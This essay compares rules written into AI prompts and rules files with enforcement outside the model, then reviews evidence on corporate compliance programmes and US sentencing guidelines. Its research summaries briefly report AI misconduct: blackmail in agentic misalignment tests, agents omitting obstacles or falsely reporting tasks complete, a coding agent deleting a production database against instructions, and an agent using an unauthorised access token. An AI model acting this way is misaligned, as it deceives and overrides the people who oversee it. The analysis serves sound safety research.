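Better evidence of an effect comes from comparing the same model with and without an instruction. Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, did this for 17 openly available models. They put 100 general questions to each model, first with no system prompt and then under each of 20 short ones, and looked at what changed inside. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which turns the output of the one before into a new set of numbers. For every layer, Usama and Chang computed a similarity score between the numbers with and without the prompt, where 1 means that the two sets have the same internal structure. They counted a layer as changed if the score fell below 0.95. (Under identical prompts the score averaged 0.997.)

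Prompts that assigned a persona, such as a Shakespearean actor, changed 50% of the layers on average in the 14 smaller models, and prompts that set a format changed 44%. Safety prompts changed only 7%, hardly more than the 5% for prompts that asked for almost nothing. The gap persisted in larger models, including the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B, where persona prompts changed about 65 layers and safety prompts about seven.

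Usama and Chang tested whether the changed layers mattered by running the models with a prompt but replacing the values in the five most affected layers with those from the run without the prompt. In 16 of the 17 models, this changed the answers to coding questions more than doing the same to the five least affected layers. They write in a heading that system prompts "are not cosmetic", and the evidence supports this for personas and formats.

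Usama and Chang take the low figure for safety prompts as a reason why users can so often talk a model out of its safety rules. The choice of questions may explain part of the low figure. A rule against harmful content doesn't apply to a history question or a request for a poem, whereas a prompt to play a Shakespearean actor should change every answer. They also found that safety prompts and the prompt "You have no restrictions" changed almost exactly the same layers by similar amounts. Their score measures how much a layer changes but not in which direction, so the models may still have treated the two differently. The experiment shows that a restraint rule leaves ordinary answers mostly unchanged, as its author would want, but not how the models would behave when a request breaks the rule.

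Two AI developers have reported on conduct more directly. In 2025 Anthropic tested models for what it called agentic misalignment, giving each model the role of a company's agent that could protect its position or its goal through a harmful act such as blackmail. Explicit prohibitions made the harmful acts rarer but did not end them, though the models tested are now out of date. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-6.2 models sometimes failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, and that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Both results support the view that written instructions change conduct. They don't show that newer models obey prohibitions better, because the Codex instructions added a step that took only a sentence in the model's report, while Anthropic's restraint rules prohibited a way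 of reaching the goal.

### When the prompt complies but the model does not

Sceptics can object that a framework's standard of success may have nothing to do with how the model behaves. Kim and colleagues call a prompt "NLD-P compliant" if it separates the rules from the task, states the constraints in advance, includes conditions for checking the answer, and lets the author revise one part without disturbing the rest. An inspector could verify all of this without running the model, so the clinic's converted prompt would pass even if the assistant told a patient to double her tablets.

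Kim and colleagues claim no gain in performance, provide no benchmarks, and leave measuring adherence across models to future work. They used an assistant configured under NLD-P to draft parts of the paper, and a human author reviewed everything it wrote, but they don't report how often it followed its rules. They acknowledge that some models follow the separation between blocks more closely than others, a property they call "schema receptivity".

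They reply that putting rules in separate blocks makes failures visible and repairable. Suppose a model update makes the clinic's assistant start recommending doses. If the prompt is one long paragraph, the manager has to work out which phrases are relevant, and she may damage the booking instructions when she rewrites it. With separate blocks, she can go straight to the dosage rule and strengthen it.

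This is convenient, but only after somebody has noticed the failure. The manager can see the rule in the blocks, but she has to read the replies to learn whether the assistant broke it. Changing one block can also affect behavior that the block doesn't cover. Kim and colleagues borrow the idea of separate modules from software engineering, where a programmer can change one module safely because it affects the others only through fixed connections. A prompt has no such separation, because the model reads all the blocks together and a word in one can influence any part of the reply. A sterner dosage rule might make the assistant refuse to remind patients to bring their 400 mg packet, and the manager wouldn't find out unless she tested that as well.

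Bandara and colleagues can more strongly claim visibility, because their system records the agent's decisions as well as its rules. Both wrong decisions left a complete trace, with the correct rules next to the faulty conclusion, so a reviewer who read the log could have found them. The $45,000 order may not need a reviewer, because the software records every tool call and a short program could search the record for orders above $10,000 that no manager had approved. If the program ran before the order went out, it could also act as a gate and hold the order back.

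## The case for enforcing rules outside the model

Advocates of enforcement want every important rule to work like a program that holds back an unapproved $45,000 order, which it can do without interpreting purchasing policy. In their view, a rule in a prompt is only a request that the model may not follow.

Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls such rules "Pretty Please" enforcement. She cites a coding agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. The agent was able to delete the data, and the instructions were the only safeguard. An access control, a setting that determines who may do what to a database, could have blocked the command regardless of why the agent issued it.

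Baracaldo says these prompts are popular because they are convenient, since anyone can write any rule into one. She accepts prompts as guidance, and her advice depends on how precisely the rule can be defined. A ban on deleting data is precise, so software should enforce it. "Prevent sycophancy" is vague, and researchers are still working out what counts, so she accepts methods that only make sycophancy less likely. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) goes further, arguing that a workflow enforces its rules only if they "are not asked of the model at all". Ordinary code should run the steps in order and call the model only where a step needs judgement, such as writing a summary. A clinic whose software attaches the AI statement to the first reply already enforces one of its five rules this way.

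### From a sentence to a check

Some rules can be translated almost word for word into checks outside the model. A rules file might contain the line "run the tests before you commit", where committing means recording a change in the project's history. *ActPlane* (2026) describes a system in which the operating system stops an agent from committing unless the tests have run and passed.

*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) automatically translates whole rules files into checks. The software first splits a file into separate rules and keeps the headings above each one, because a rule's meaning can depend on them. For example, "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" applies only to backend tests. A language model then rewrites each rule as a self-contained sentence and assigns it to one of four kinds. For three of the kinds, a coding agent writes a short program that detects violations,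 tries it on the project and revises it if it seems to raise false alarms. The checks run while another agent works on the project, and that agent receives an error message for each violation so that it can correct it.

Sharma illustrates the four kinds with Microsoft's own rules file for Visual Studio Code, a popular program for editing code.

| Kind of rule | Example | How the check works | Response to a violation |
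|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | Never use "npm run compile" | A wrapper around the command inspects each call | Blocks the command |
| Code style | No brackets around a lone parameter in certain functions | A parser searches the code for the pattern | Reports the file and line |
| Project structure | New files in one folder must go into one of four subfolders | A program maps the files and the links between them | Reports the misplaced file |
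| Design principles | Don't use another component's storage keys | A language model reads the change | Warns, but does not block |

In the first three rows, a language model helps write the check but has no part in running it. Developers can also read the finished code to see how the software interpreted their rule, which they cannot see from a prompt.

Sharma tested the system on 300 bug-fixing tasks from 12 open-source projects. A language model wrote the rules files from the projects' existing documentation and settings. An agent that received the rules only as text produced changes with no violations in 67.0% of tasks (201 of 300). With the checks and up to five rounds of correction, it did so in 88.3% (265 of 300). It also fixed more bugs (172 against 159), though the average task took 422 seconds instead of 328. When a second AI model criticised the agent's work instead, 50.3% of tasks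 had no violations. That figure is doubtful because Sharma reports identical numbers for the critic's own verdict on the same changes.

The comparison is biased towards the checks because they supplied both the feedback and the score. An agent that learns which check it failed and can try again should pass more of them. Where a check implemented a rule incorrectly, the agent could raise its score by following the error, and this probably happened sometimes. When people examined a sample of 384 violations that the checks had flagged in the projects' existing code, they agreed with 82.81%, so about one flag in six was wrong. The count of fixed bugs is better evidence because it came from the benchmark's own tests, and it shows that the checks did not get in the way of the work. Sharma did not run the agent without a rules file, so the experiment can't show how much the text achieved by itself.

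Some false alarms are deliberate. If a rule is ambiguous, the software applies the strict interpretation, so "Use pnpm" blocks three rival tools everywhere in the project. Sharma argues that developers can reword the rule after a false alarm, whereas a violation that nobody notices stays in the code.

### Which rules can become code

Many rules that people write are harder to convert. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files, in which a language model identified 870 security rules. Yan asked how many of these rules matched a control already built into Claude Code, such as a setting that denies a particular command. Two security practitioners checked a sample. About 4.4% of the rules had a match under a strict standard, which required the control to cover the whole rule, and up to about 16% did under looser standards.

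A setting can enforce the rule "do not run rails credentials" by denying that command. The built-in controls can't enforce "never commit secrets", because they check commands and file locations, and a secret is in the content. Other rules depend on a condition that the software can't detect. For example, a developer may want the agent to publish a package only when making a release, but blocking the publishing command would block real releases too.

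Yan counted only controls that need no programming, so some of the other 95% of rules may still be enforceable with custom code. A team could write a scanner that searches each commit for passwords, for example. But whoever writes a rule gets no sign of whether anything enforces it. Yan calls the rules file a "write-only channel", and found that words such as "never" and "must" didn't reliably indicate whether a rule had a control behind it.

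Guards also have a mathematical limit. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) define a policy as a set of forbidden outputs, and call a guard exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. They prove that, for a model that can produce any finite text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if some algorithm always finishes and correctly classifies any text as forbidden or permitted. The two conditions are equivalent because such an algorithm can serve as the guard, and an exact guard would itself provide the algorithm.

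Software can always determine whether a text contains a phrase from a banned list, but it can't always determine in advance whether a program would ever perform a harmful action. If it could, it could also solve the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop, and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can answer that for all programs. However, a monitor can exactly enforce a closely related rule by watching a program run and stopping it just before a harmful action. This works only if somebody has listed the harmful actions and the monitor can detect and stop every one.

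The theorem matters less in practice than its title suggests. Real models have a maximum output length, and an exact guard always exists in principle for outputs of limited length. The proof also gives no error rate, so an imperfect guard might fail very rarely. The clinic's dosage filter fails because nobody has written a complete definition of dosage advice, not because of the theorem.

The clinic can still benefit from distinguishing text from actions. It can't list every sentence that amounts to medical advice, but its booking system can refuse any request to cancel another patient's appointment, whatever the assistant writes.

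### Four coding agents, a rules file and a gate

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) set out to compare a rules file with a gate. Dhuri deposited his hypotheses and analysis code before the experiment, which used four coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI, and OpenCode running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The agents did a three-step task in each of several small web applications, 20 for Claude Code and mostly 12 for the others. They worked with no rules file, a 278-word rules file, or placebo text of about the same length. Dhuri then ran tests the agents had never seen.

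| Agent | No file | Rules file | Placebo text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 98.5% | 97.2% | 95.0% |
| Codex CLI | 99.0% | 67.7% | 100.0% |
| Gemini CLI | 96.0% | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek | 99.1% | 96.7% | 97.9% |

Each percentage is the average share of hidden tests that the finished applications passed. With the rules file, three agents' scores barely changed, while Codex CLI's fell by almost a third.

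Two of the rules conflicted. One required an idempotency key, a unique label that lets software avoid carrying out the same request twice, for any operation that a caller might repeat. The other required the agent to implement exactly what each task specified. Codex CLI required the key even where the task didn't specify one, and many of Dhuri's tests failed because they never sent a key. In 11 of its 36 steps, the agent reported the task complete after its own tests had passed, although the application passed fewer than half of the hidden tests.

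Codex CLI therefore lost its points by obeying a rule. Dhuri grants that its interpretation was defensible, because another line in the file called for the strictest reading of anything ambiguous. The drop was also large partly because each application had only 5 to 12 tests, and a single misreading could fail most of them. Even so, the result supports the complaint that an author can't predict which of two conflicting rules a given agent will follow, though it is hard to reconcile with the broader claim that written rules do nothing.

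Code would have made the outcome predictable, but not necessarily better. In Baracaldo's example, one rule forbids an agent to send emails and another requires it to alert an emergency contact if a user is in danger of self-harm. A gate that enforces the first rule will block the alert every time, unless somebody has noticed the conflict and written an exception.

The rules file was also meant to prevent certain bugs, such as errors in handling money. No agent produced the kinds of bugs Dhuri checked for, with or without the file, so this part of the experiment could not show a benefit.

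In further tests, three of the agents were tested on four kinds of boundary. For three of the four, Dhuri placed a gate between the agent and a simulated service. The gate compared each request with a fixed list and contained no language model. The agents attempted a forbidden action in 5 of 90 gated steps, three without the rules file and two with it. All five attempts came from OpenCode, and the gate blocked them. In the placebo arm, which had no gate, agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs.

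Dhuri designed the boundaries so that he could list every forbidden request in advance, which makes the gate's perfect record less impressive. As he points out, the result doesn't show how well a gate would enforce boundaries that a team can't list.

The experiment didn't fairly test the rules file at these three boundaries. Dhuri had planned to run the agents with and without the file, both with the gate and without it, but his script used the gate every time. He discovered the error on 12 November, more than two weeks after the experiment. The study therefore can't show whether the file alone would have stopped an agent from crossing, and the difference between three attempts and two is too small to mean anything. At the fourth boundary, which had no gate, no agent crossed in 15 runs with the file or 15 without it.

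One secondary count suggests that the file did have some effect. In all five runs without the file at one boundary, OpenCode used an access token that it had not been given for the task. In the five runs with the file, which forbade this, it tried once, and the gate stopped it. Dhuri concludes that the file acted as advice. His measurements fit that conclusion, but the study lacks the comparison that would have tested the advice against the gate. He had also switched off the agents' normal requests for permission, so the results don't show how often a supervised agent would cross a boundary.

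### Repairing an answer

A gate works well for actions because the software can refuse them. A chatbot still has to send the patient a reply, so an external check on its answers usually has to repair them too. For example, the clinic's software sends an overlong reply back to be shortened.

In *Logical AI OS*, Yuan (2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of this kind of repair. His software uses fixed patterns to find explicit requirements in a user's message, such as a length or number of list items. It checks the model's answer against each requirement and sends the model any that failed, along with the target. He tested it with 329 Chinese prompts on four small models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model).

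| Model | Fully compliant answers, model alone | With the external layer | Extra generation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 167 | 259 | 66% |
| 7 billion | 209 | 284 | 54% |
| 14 billion | 215 | 281 | 53% |
| 7 billion, trained to reason step by step | 170 | 238 | 43% |

In two further set-ups, the software also added the requirements to the prompt. With these included, the gain ranged from 52 to 92 answers. Yuan measured the extra time on a slightly earlier version.

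A second attempt alone did not explain the improvement. When Yuan told the two 7-billion-parameter models only to answer again and meet all the requirements, the number of compliant answers rose by 2 and 6, increases that could easily be due to chance. His layer named the failed requirement, but it also controlled the length while the model was writing, so the experiment can't show how much each feature contributed.

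Asking the model whether it had complied would have been a poor substitute for the external check. In one trial, a 7-billion-parameter model reported fixing 25 faults, but 18 remained. This is a reason to doubt frameworks in which the assistant audits itself, like the ChatGPT profile described earlier, although newer and larger models may report more accurately.

Repairing answers to meet requirements such as length made some of them worse. Yuan had two AI models judge samples of 60 answers that the layer had tried to repair. Rewriting the whole answer made 52% to 78% of the previously usable answers unusable, depending on the model and the judge. A more cautious version, which kept the original unless the repair met every requirement, made 21% to 28% unusable.

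Filters that only block also stop harmless replies, which is a bigger problem when violations are rare. Suppose the clinic's assistant writes 2,000 replies a week and 20 of them contain dosage advice. A filter that catches 80% of these and wrongly stops 2% of the rest would hold back 16 bad replies and about 40 harmless ones. About 70% of the replies it stops would be harmless, and either a nurse would have to review them or the patients would have to wait.

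Yuan's gains also depend on what his software recognised as a requirement. In two sets of newly worded requests, it detected 63% and 84% of the requests. It also wrongly classified 15% of decoy sentences as requests, and could then require changes nobody wanted. His score left out any requirement the software missed, so an answer could break one and count as fully compliant.

### Checks that nobody has tested

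An external check can itself be cosmetic. A Claude Code hook script blocks an action by exiting with code 2. Programs conventionally report failure with exit code 1, but Crosley warns in *Claude Code Hooks Explained* that exit code 1 blocks nothing. A programmer who follows the convention can therefore write a script that correctly detects a forbidden command and then lets it run. The project's owner can show this hook to a customer or an auditor, but it offers no more protection than a sentence in a prompt.

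Translating a rule into code can introduce less obvious errors. *PolicyGuard* (2026) points out that software may apply a translated rule with perfect consistency, and even prove that it did, without showing that the translation matches the original rule. In Sharma's experiment, 780 of 781 generated checks were valid Python, but valid code can still test for the wrong thing.

Yuan found errors in his own checker after two AI auditors examined a sample of its verdicts. According to the first, 49 of the 94 violations it had reported in the structure of answers were the checker's mistakes, such as failing to recognise numbered lists as lists. Another 15 came from misunderstanding the user's request, so only 30 were real. Yuan corrected the checker and ran the experiment again, and the table shows the figures from that second run. Dhuri's programs flagged 31 suspected bugs, but when he read the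 code, he found that all of them were false alarms.

Both researchers found these errors because someone checked individual verdicts. A company that counts only the violations its software blocks could mistake the same false alarms for evidence that the software works.

*ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another system for checking agents' use of tools, warns that determinism "is not the same as correctness". It recommends, among other things, scenarios written by people who did not write the rules, and mutation tests, in which a tester deliberately damages a rule to see whether any existing test fails. At the clinic, the manager could delete the word "tablets" from the dosage filter and run its tests again. If they still pass, none of them checks whether the filter stops the assistant from telling a patient to take two more tablets.

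## Whether corporate compliance programmes reduce misconduct

By the early 2000s, more than 90% of the 500 largest US companies reported having an ethics code, and about three-quarters ran some form of diversity training. Researchers knew much less about whether these measures worked. Krawiec found only three large studies of whether the structures recommended in the US sentencing guidelines reduce illegal conduct, and none supported the idea. Later studies have found more encouraging results for some features, especially putting someone in charge of the programme. Misconduct is hard to measure, though, because people try to hide it.

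### Codes, courses and full programmes

In a 2001 study, the business ethics researcher Mark Schwartz interviewed 57 employees at four large Canadian companies for about an hour each. The employees could not name specific occasions when their employer's code had changed their behaviour, and some had never looked at it. Schwartz concluded that codes may change behaviour, but only "on very rare occasions". His interviews would have missed some of the effect, because an employee who never considers taking a bribe has no such occasion to recall. Employees who had taken bribes would also have had good reason not to mention it.

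M. Cash Mathews compared the codes of 485 companies with the civil and administrative actions that four federal agencies brought against them between 1973 and 1980, and found little relationship. But companies had more violations if their codes mentioned protecting the company's reputation or required employees to sign statements of compliance. Mathews suggested that executives at law-abiding companies may feel no need to convince anyone of their good name. If so, companies added these provisions because of their violations.

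Training can leave a similar gap between what people know and what they do. Katerina Bezrukova and Karen Jehn reviewed twenty studies of diversity training and found that participants often became more aware of the issues, but found little evidence that they behaved differently afterwards. Bezrukova and Jehn thought it was too early to draw any general conclusion.

*Ethical Compliance Programs and Corporate Illegality* (McKendall, DeMarr and Jones-Rikkers, 2002) tested nearly the whole package that the sentencing guidelines recommend, which addresses the objection that a code or a course was never supposed to work alone. The study compared companies' compliance structures with their violations of workplace safety rules enforced by the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). By Krawiec's account, the structures had no effect on illegality in general. The one robust finding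 was that companies with more of them also had more wilful and repeated violations, the kinds that managers are most likely to know about. McKendall and colleagues speculated that some companies use a programme to hide managers' involvement or to reduce the company's liability.

A more innocent explanation is that compliance programmes create evidence of what employers knew. Whether a violation counts as wilful depends largely on that knowledge, and training records and internal audits prove it. A programme could therefore increase the number of violations classified as wilful without causing any.

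A company's financial performance may also affect misconduct more than its compliance programme does. In the safety study, financial performance was the only control variable with a significant effect, and companies with declining profits had more violations. *Motive, Opportunity, Choice, and Corporate Illegality* (1997), another of Krawiec's three studies, used data on 80 US industrial organisations and found more serious environmental violations in less profitable industries.

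Employee surveys give a more favourable picture. ECI, a membership body for ethics and compliance professionals, surveys American workers about misconduct in their workplaces. Its *State of Ethics in Large Companies* reports that companies with at least 90,000 employees have half as many rule violations if their programme is effective. Surveying employees is sensible because they see things that inspectors never find. But ECI compared effective programmes with all the others, and low misconduct is itself one reason to call a programme effective. Ethical Systems, in *Compliance & Ethics Programs*, also considers programmes at least somewhat successful statistically, but it relies partly on the Ethics Resource Center, which is now part of ECI, so its assessment is not fully independent.

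A more recent review, *Compliance Management Systems* (2021), takes an intermediate position. Firms with certain types of system seem to have fewer violations, but the effect is modest, and a system also needs managers with suitable attitudes.

### Why an effective programme can look like a failure

Most of these studies count detected violations, and a compliance programme can change how many are detected. Suppose a company's employees break a rule 100 times a year and the company or a regulator detects 10% of the cases. The company then introduces a programme that halves the violations, and its new hotline and auditors triple the share detected. Detected violations rise from 10 to 15 a year, even though actual violations fall from 100 to 50.

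| Situation | Actual violations | Share detected | Recorded violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Effective programme | 50 | 30% | 15 |
| Programme that teaches concealment | 100 | 5% | 5 |

The effective programme prevented 50 violations, but the number recorded rose by 50%. If a programme multiplies the number of violations by *r* and the detection rate by *k*, it multiplies the recorded number by *rk*, which is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 here. A programme that halves violations therefore reduces the recorded number only if the detection rate less than doubles.

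New York's attorney general accused Intel of something close to the last row of the table. *The Criminalization of Compliance* (Haugh, 2017) describes Intel's compliance programme as having been a national model, and in 2001 the *Harvard Business Review* published an article on how the company avoided antitrust litigation. The attorney general's complaint quoted executives who urged colleagues to be careful what they wrote and to delete messages after reading them. It alleged that the programme's actual effect "was to school Intel executives in cover-up, rather than compliance". That is one side's claim in a lawsuit, but an employee who has learned which phrases attract a prosecutor's attention can use the knowledge to avoid either the conduct or the phrases, and the company's record will look better in both cases.

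The detection problem is worst for internal counts, such as calls to a hotline, because a good programme encourages people to call. It is a weaker objection to the safety study, because OSHA's inspectors don't work for the company and a programme has less influence on what they find.

Another bias arises because companies with more misconduct may be more likely to adopt programmes. Suppose one company has 40 recorded violations in a year, adopts a programme in response and gets down to 30. Another has 10 a year and sees no need for a programme. A researcher who compares the two afterwards will find three times as many violations at the company with the programme, although the programme may have cut them by a quarter. Following each company over time avoids this mistake but can overstate the programme's effect. If the first company normally has 30 violations a year and the 40 came from an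 unlucky year, the number would have fallen without the programme.

### Counting completed courses

Companies could judge whether their compliance programmes work better than outside researchers can, since they have the internal data. Hui Chen, a former compliance expert at the US Justice Department, and Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School complained in *Why Compliance Programs Fail* (2018) that firms mostly measure the wrong things. A typical measure is the share of employees who have completed a training course.

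If 98% of employees complete a course on bribery, the directors still don't know whether anybody learned anything or whether the company now pays fewer bribes. The people who pay the bribes may be among the other 2%, or they may have clicked through the slides without reading them. To measure whether the course reduces bribery, the company could give it to half of its sales offices this year and the rest next year, and have auditors examine the same number of suspicious payments in both groups so that differences in detection don't distort the comparison.

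Completion rates cost less to track than outcomes and rarely reveal anything embarrassing. A company that measures outcomes may produce evidence against itself. In one discrimination case that Krawiec cites, a court admitted as evidence remarks that managers had made when a consultant asked them for examples of stereotypes. Lawyers afterwards advised employers to hold "jury worthy" training sessions, in which managers avoid discussing their prejudices and trainers write every handout with a future trial in mind. Such sessions may impress a jury, but it's hard to see how teaching managers not to mention their prejudices would change them.

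### Putting somebody in charge

*Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) avoided the problem of hidden violations by using data that employers have to report. Medium-sized and large private employers in the United States send the government an annual breakdown of their workforce by race, sex and type of job. The study combined these reports for 708 workplaces from 1971 to 2002 with a survey of when the employers had introduced each of seven diversity programmes. It could then compare the same workplace with and without a programme, while allowing for changes that affected all workplaces in a given year.

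The table gives the change in the odds that a manager belonged to each group. These odds are the ratio of managers from that group to all other managers.

| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | No clear change | +4% |
| Mentoring | No clear change | +24% | No clear change |
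| Networking | +8% | No clear change | −9% |
| Diversity evaluations of managers | +6% | No clear change | −8% |
| Diversity training | No clear change | −7% | No clear change |

Each programme in the first three rows makes a person or group responsible for progress. In the average workplace that set up a committee, white women's share of management jobs rose from 23.0% to an estimated 26.2%, and black women's from 1.4% to 1.8%. After training, the most popular programme that the government didn't require, white women's share didn't change and black women's fell slightly.

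To explain this, Kalev and colleagues turn to the sociologist Max Weber, who argued that executives should appoint specialists to pursue specialised goals. Line managers have production quotas and budgets to meet, so if diversity is everybody's job they tend to leave it to somebody else. A committee or officer keeps asking about it. Federal contractors at the time had to appoint an affirmative action officer, and the rules required that this officer have "authority, resources, support of and access to top management". (President Trump revoked the executive order behind these rules in January 2025.)

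They also report that training and the other weaker programmes worked better in workplaces where somebody was responsible for diversity. But for each of the four programmes, the improvement was statistically clear for only one of the three disadvantaged groups. Training, for example, had a better effect on white women's chances when somebody was in charge, but having somebody in charge made no clear difference for black women or black men.

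Outside pressure also seemed to help. After a government compliance review, the odds rose by about 8% for white women and for black men. After a discrimination lawsuit, they rose by 15% for white women and by 3% to 5% for black women and black men. But each additional formal personnel policy, such as written job descriptions or promotion guidelines, was associated with odds about 1.5% lower for black women and black men. In *How Firms Turn Middle Managers into Diversity Leaders*, a later study of more than 800 firms, Kalev and Dobbin again found that "paper" policies often did harm, while task forces and recruitment led by managers helped a great deal.

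The main doubt about the 2006 study is whether the committees caused the change. Comparing each workplace with itself over time removes permanent differences between employers, but an employer might hire a new chief executive who both sets up a committee and promotes more women. The committee would then appear to have caused a change that the executive made. The study's outcome, the share of women in management, is also only an indirect measure of misconduct. That share can rise while some managers continue to discriminate, and the reports put nearly all managers in a single category, so they don't show who reached the top jobs.

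Even so, the study casts doubt on how much the safety study proved. McKendall and colleagues tested every part of the recommended programme except the appointment of a specific person to run it.

### When regulators keep watching

Evidence on pollution comes closer to measuring illegal conduct. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. Toffel and Short, in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, examined industrial facilities that committed to this self-policing. On average, the facilities then had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution, and regulators scrutinised them less.

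The choice of measure was important because regulators who inspect a facility less often will find fewer violations there even if nothing has improved. Toxic releases don't depend on inspections in the same way. Toffel and Short found evidence of the benefit only at facilities that already had clean records, not at those with a history of problems, which regulators would most like to reform.

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied which facilities subject to the Clean Air Act kept their promises to regulate themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, but also if they had volunteered without an explicit threat of punishment. A facility that volunteers under threat may only want to end the threat. Facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through,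 and Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

Australia's competition regulator has encouraged companies to adopt compliance programmes since 1991, and has sometimes forced them to. Parker and Nielsen surveyed 999 of the country's largest businesses for *An Empirical Study of the Implementation of Trade Practices Compliance Systems*. Most had implemented the recommended systems only in part, and often for show, though enforcement by the regulator led to more complete ones. Many programmes were therefore too limited to be a fair test of whether such programmes reduce misconduct. The survey did not measure violations, so it does not show whether the more complete programmes worked.

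### What carries over to AI

Some features of a company programme have a close equivalent in an AI framework, and others exist only in the organisation around it.

| Feature | Record in companies | Equivalent in an AI framework |
|---|---|---|
| Code of conduct | Little sign of an effect by itself | A system prompt or rules file |
| Training | More awareness, little change in conduct | The developer's training of the model |
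| A responsible person or group | The broadest gains | Someone who can change the assistant or switch it off |
| Monitoring | Usually part of the responsible person's work | Logs, external checks and people who read transcripts |
| Outside enforcement | More follow-through, fuller systems | None in the model; courts, regulators and customers can put pressure on its owner |

The poor record of codes of conduct is weak evidence against system prompts, because a model always processes its prompt, while some of Schwartz's interviewees hadn't read their employer's code. Staff training is even less comparable to model training, since employees can soon forget a course, but a developer's training changes the model itself. The clinic with the appointment assistant can't change the model by writing a prompt or training its staff.

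A prompt cannot assign responsibility, the feature that did best in Kalev's study. It can give the model the title of compliance officer, but not a budget, access to the director or the power to take the assistant offline. If the clinic wants this feature, it has to give those things to a person, along with enough hours to read transcripts. A prompt also cannot supply outside enforcement, because nobody will collect a fine that it threatens. The threat may still influence the model's answers, as any sentence might.

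An AI assistant is easier to monitor than a company because its conversations can be saved in full, while no company has a transcript of everything its employees did last year. Suppose a clinic's assistant gives improper dosage advice 20 times a week, and the clinic hears about two of these cases from patients. A new framework cuts the number to 10, and a new filter flags six. Recorded cases have tripled even though actual cases have halved, just as recorded misconduct might rise after a company opens a hotline. But if the clinic kept its old transcripts, a nurse can read random samples from before and after the change and apply the same standard to both.

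### Bad programmes or bad measurement

Critics can read this record as a failure, because research using interviews, agency records and inspections has found little sign that codes or courses change conduct. By 2003 advice on ethics and compliance was an industry worth billions of dollars, so its customers could have afforded better evidence if they had wanted it. The link with wilful violations and the Intel case suggest that some programmes may help people break the law.

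Defenders of compliance programmes can reply that hardly anybody has tested them properly. There are few large studies, and they rely on detected violations and often treat serious and token programmes as the same thing. Serious violations are also rare, which makes a real improvement hard to detect. If a company averages two independent violations a year, it will have one or none in about 41% of years by chance. A researcher would need data from many companies or many years to recognise a programme that had halved the rate.

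Some defenders of compliance programmes doubt that proof is necessary. Kaplan, in *A 30-Year Experiment in Ethics and Compliance*, bases his confidence on logic and quotes the lawyer Joe Murphy, who answers "does compliance work" by asking "does management work?" Murphy has a point, since a company can hardly prevent bribery without some form of management. But the question can be answered when it is about a particular technique. Kalev and colleagues studied seven techniques and found different results for committees and courses.

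The critics have the better case on codes and courses used alone, because studies with quite different weaknesses reach the same conclusion about them. For programmes with a person in charge and oversight by a regulator, the defenders are right that the evidence is thin, and most of it is favourable. A judge setting a company's fine therefore needs to know which kind of programme it had, which a certificate that every employee finished the course doesn't show.

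## What the US sentencing guidelines reward

When a federal court in the United States fines a company, it consults Chapter Eight of the sentencing guidelines, which lowers the fine if the company had an effective compliance programme at the time of the crime. The chapter took effect in November 1991. The U.S. Sentencing Commission, an independent agency within the judicial branch, wrote it to give companies a financial reason to police themselves. For this to work, the Commission had to define how a real programme differs from a cosmetic one.

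### What counts as an effective programme

The definition is in section 8B2.1 of the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025). An organisation must exercise due diligence to prevent and detect crime, and it must promote a culture of ethical conduct and respect for the law. At a minimum, it needs:

1. standards and procedures to prevent and detect crime;
2. a board that understands and oversees the programme, a senior executive with overall responsibility, and someone who runs it from day to day with adequate resources, authority and direct access to the board;
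3. reasonable efforts to keep people with a history of illegal conduct out of positions of authority;
4. training for everyone from the board down, suited to their roles;
5. monitoring, auditing, periodic evaluation and a way for employees to report crimes without fear of retaliation;
6. incentives to follow the programme, and discipline for people who commit crimes or fail to take reasonable steps against them;
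7. a reasonable response to any crime it detects, including changes to the programme.

The organisation must also assess its risks periodically. For example, if its sales staff can set prices, it needs procedures against price-fixing. Small organisations can be less formal. Their managers may train employees at ordinary staff meetings and monitor them by walking around.

A code of conduct alone shouldn't qualify, because the guidelines define standards and procedures as ones "reasonably capable of reducing the likelihood of criminal conduct". The guidelines also require a person in charge with real authority, the feature that did best in Kalev's study of diversity programmes. But section 8B2.1 doesn't specify how much crime a programme must prevent or how anyone should measure this. A single crime isn't enough to disqualify a programme, since every company that reaches sentencing has failed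 to prevent at least one. Judges are also supposed to consider industry practice, which encourages the comparison with competitors that Krawiec criticised.

### How a programme lowers the fine

The court first sets a base fine, which is the largest of three amounts: the company's gain, a figure from a table that reflects the seriousness of the offence, and any loss the company caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The court then calculates a culpability score, which determines the multipliers for the fine. Every organisation starts with 5 points.

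| Fact about the organisation | Change in score |
|---|---|
| People with authority took part in the crime, condoned it or were wilfully ignorant of it | +1 to +5, depending mainly on size |
| It has a recent record of similar misconduct | +1 or +2 |
| It violated a court order or a condition of probation | +1 or +2 |
| It obstructed justice | +3 |
| It had an effective compliance programme | −3 |
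| It accepted responsibility | −1 |
| It accepted responsibility and cooperated fully | −2 |
| It did both, and promptly reported the crime before an investigation was imminent | −5 |

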